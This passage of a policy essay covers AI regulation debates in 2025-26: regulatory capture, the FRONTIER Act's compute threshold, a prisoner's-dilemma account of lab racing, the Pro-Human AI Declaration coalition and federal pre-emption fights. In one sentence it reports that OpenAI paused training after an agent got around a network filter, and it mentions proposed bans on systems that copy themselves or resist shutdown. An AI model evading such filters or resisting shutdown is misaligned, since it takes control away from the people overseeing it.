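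David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, makes the same charge from the right, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks uses the charge to argue against regulation, while Gebru wants more of it, so a legislator who accepts the charge still has to decide whether to regulate more or less. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, which quotes Sacks alongside Seymour, accepts much of the charge and concludes that AI companies should be nationalised.

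Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on whom it covers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would apply only to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching the threshold would take

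10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 69 million hours of chip time, at a cost of about $140 million. A start-up that can't raise that much would be exempt, so the bill would burden the largest companies and spare most of their smaller rivals. A licence required of every developer would do the opposite.

Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. A mild national law that overrides stricter state laws would suit them better than an expensive licence, and their trade groups have put much more visible effort into getting such a law.

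### Why the safety side fears a race

People who fear extinction have their own account of corporate power, in which competition makes the companies dangerous. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model from game theory. Suppose two laboratories rate each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with laboratory A's rating given first in each pair.

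| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each gain a point by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had slowed down. A penalty of more than one point for racing would change both decisions, if someone could detect racing and impose the penalty.

On this view, replacing a reckless chief executive with a thoughtful one does little good, because the thoughtful one faces the same payoff table. Critics can object that the table leaves out everyone outside the two laboratories, such as the residents of Memphis. They can also question its numbers, since an executive who thought that racing would probably kill her would not give it a 4. Those who race usually reply that somebody else will build the system anyway and that they would build it more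 carefully, which is close to the justification Hao attributes to empires.

Staff at the AI companies gave this account some support on 28 July 2026 in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, while the software developer Simon Willison counted 1,324. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi endorses the request but points out that it is for mechanisms to use later, not for a slowdown now.

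Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed a request that was addressed to someone else and would not oblige his company to do anything. Still, in the model above, a laboratory would need a way to verify what its rivals are doing before it could safely slow down.

The companies then showed that they could stop on their own, at least briefly. By their own accounts, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks that August, and Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. In September OpenAI said it would pause further training of its most capable models after an agent got around a network filter. These pauses are some evidence for the view of Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their "Stochastic Parrots" coauthors that the race consists of decisions. They are weaker evidence that a company would give up its position for long, because each company chose when to stop and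 kept the right to decide when to resume.

Campaigners outside the companies had already asked for more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter. The 2023 pause letter had called for independent experts to establish that systems were safe. The later statement gives the public a much larger role, because public opposition could keep the ban in place even after the experts were satisfied.

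### Who signs together

Joint action began soon after the dispute over the pause letter. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, called for three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

The broadest alliance so far produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles published in March 2026. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that participants drafted it in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Hardin works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part. The principles include a ban on superintelligence on the same two conditions as before, legal liability for developers, criminal penalties for some executives, and rights over personal data. One principle, headed "No Regulatory Capture", would deny companies undue influence over the rules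 that govern them.

The signatories included teachers' and actors' unions, the consumer group Public Citizen, PauseAI, Bengio, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Meredith Whittaker, who had criticised people for acting only once a danger reached the privileged, also signed. So did both Effective Altruism Estonia and Globaïa, whose guide to the TESCREAL ideologies closely follows Gebru and Torres. People can evidently disagree about an idea's history and still want the same limits on the companies that profit from it.

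DAIR, the AI Now Institute and AlgorithmWatch, which are among the critics' best-known organisations, do not appear among the organisations listed. They may have declined, or nobody may have asked them. They might have reason to hesitate, since the text includes a lengthy defence of family, faith, children and individual liberty, but no principle mentions discrimination, data workers or the environment. A coalition that runs from the actors' union to Bannon can agree on the power of companies partly because it leaves out those subjects, which are a feminist or decolonial critic's main reasons to care about that power.

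Müller and Spielkamp keep their distance for a different reason. They think genuine dialogue with longtermists is impossible as long as longtermists weigh present rights against enormous numbers of future people, because the future people will always outweigh those rights. This is a good reason not to let longtermists set AlgorithmWatch's priorities, but a poor one for refusing a joint demand for liability, especially as the declaration contains no such calculation.

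### Washington and the states

The alliance has faced its biggest test in the fight over federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology companies want one set of national rules, but states have passed most American AI laws, including many on the harms that critics emphasise. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

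The Trump administration then tried to get the same result without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous. The article also describes a law Colorado passed in 2024 to protect people from discrimination by algorithms in decisions such as hiring and lending. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, but before any court ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice, which the privacy group EPIC said removed important testing requirements.

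In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that combined twice-yearly audits of the leading AI laboratories with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Labour unions and consumer advocates were among those who objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also objected, saying the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Because their reasons differed, a revision could satisfy one group without addressing the other's objections.

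The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July, would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, protections for minors, or rules for businesses that use AI. A state could therefore still punish an employer for using biased hiring software, but would have less power over the company that built it.

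In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan proposed "floor pre-emption", which would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her version would also add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. This version offers something to each side because states could go further on present harms while the federal government examined the process that safety researchers fear most.

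Support for that division of labour extends well beyond both groups. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November governors of both parties asked Congress to let the federal government handle national and international risks and leave states room to regulate how people use AI. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), a Republican legislator from Utah said much the same and called three years "a lifetime in AI". Neither he nor EPIC's director expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within twelve months.

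The hardest choice, which nobody has yet had to make, would come if Congress offered strict federal control of the most powerful models in exchange for states giving up their laws against algorithmic discrimination. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might reluctantly accept, but a civil rights group would have good reason to refuse. Each could accuse the other of betraying the public to benefit the companies.

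### Where the agreement ends

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Marc Andreessen, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants international limits and an off switch, while DAIR wants marginalised communities to help design technology and to be able to refuse it. Both would restrain the builders whom Andreessen celebrates. Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that critical scholars can become fatalistic about reform, though on their own reading DAIR's text treats AI as something people can reshape or reject. Their comparison uses only one document per camp, which is a small sample.

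The two sides disagree about whether general AI is possible. Hao says there is no scientific evidence that anyone can build it, and Bender thinks that discussing it as a real prospect helps the people selling it. Bender could in principle support a ban, since banning something impossible would do no harm, but signing would lend credibility to a claim she considers false. Legislators can avoid this problem by banning specific behaviours. The declaration, for example, would forbid systems designed to copy themselves or resist being shut down, which people can support without believing in superintelligence.

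They also disagree about whether anyone should build a safe version. The October 2025 statement would allow superintelligence once its two conditions were met, and many signatories of the staff letter are trying to build it. Gebru and Torres want developers to abandon the goal permanently. This disagreement makes little difference in the short run, because all of them except the builders would stop the same projects now. Hao wants companies to make tools that help doctors and teachers instead of replacing them, and the declaration describes the AI its signatories want in almost the same terms.

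The role of the security services divides safety advocates and critics more sharply, and sooner. Safety advocates need someone who can inspect a secret model and halt a training run, which in practice often means national security officials. Lau and colleagues note that the House's new AI safety caucus plans to draw on contacts in the intelligence agencies when an AI system malfunctions. The critics associate those agencies with surveillance, border control and selecting targets in Gaza. Hao adds that Silicon Valley recommended controls on chip exports to China as an alternative to regulation at home.

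Both sides have a point about the suspension of Anthropic's models. It showed that a government can take a powerful system off the market under existing law, which the signatories of the pause letter had wanted and the companies had resisted. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners. They give a woman in Nairobi or Memphis no right to be heard, and they don't stop the government that imposes them from using the same models.
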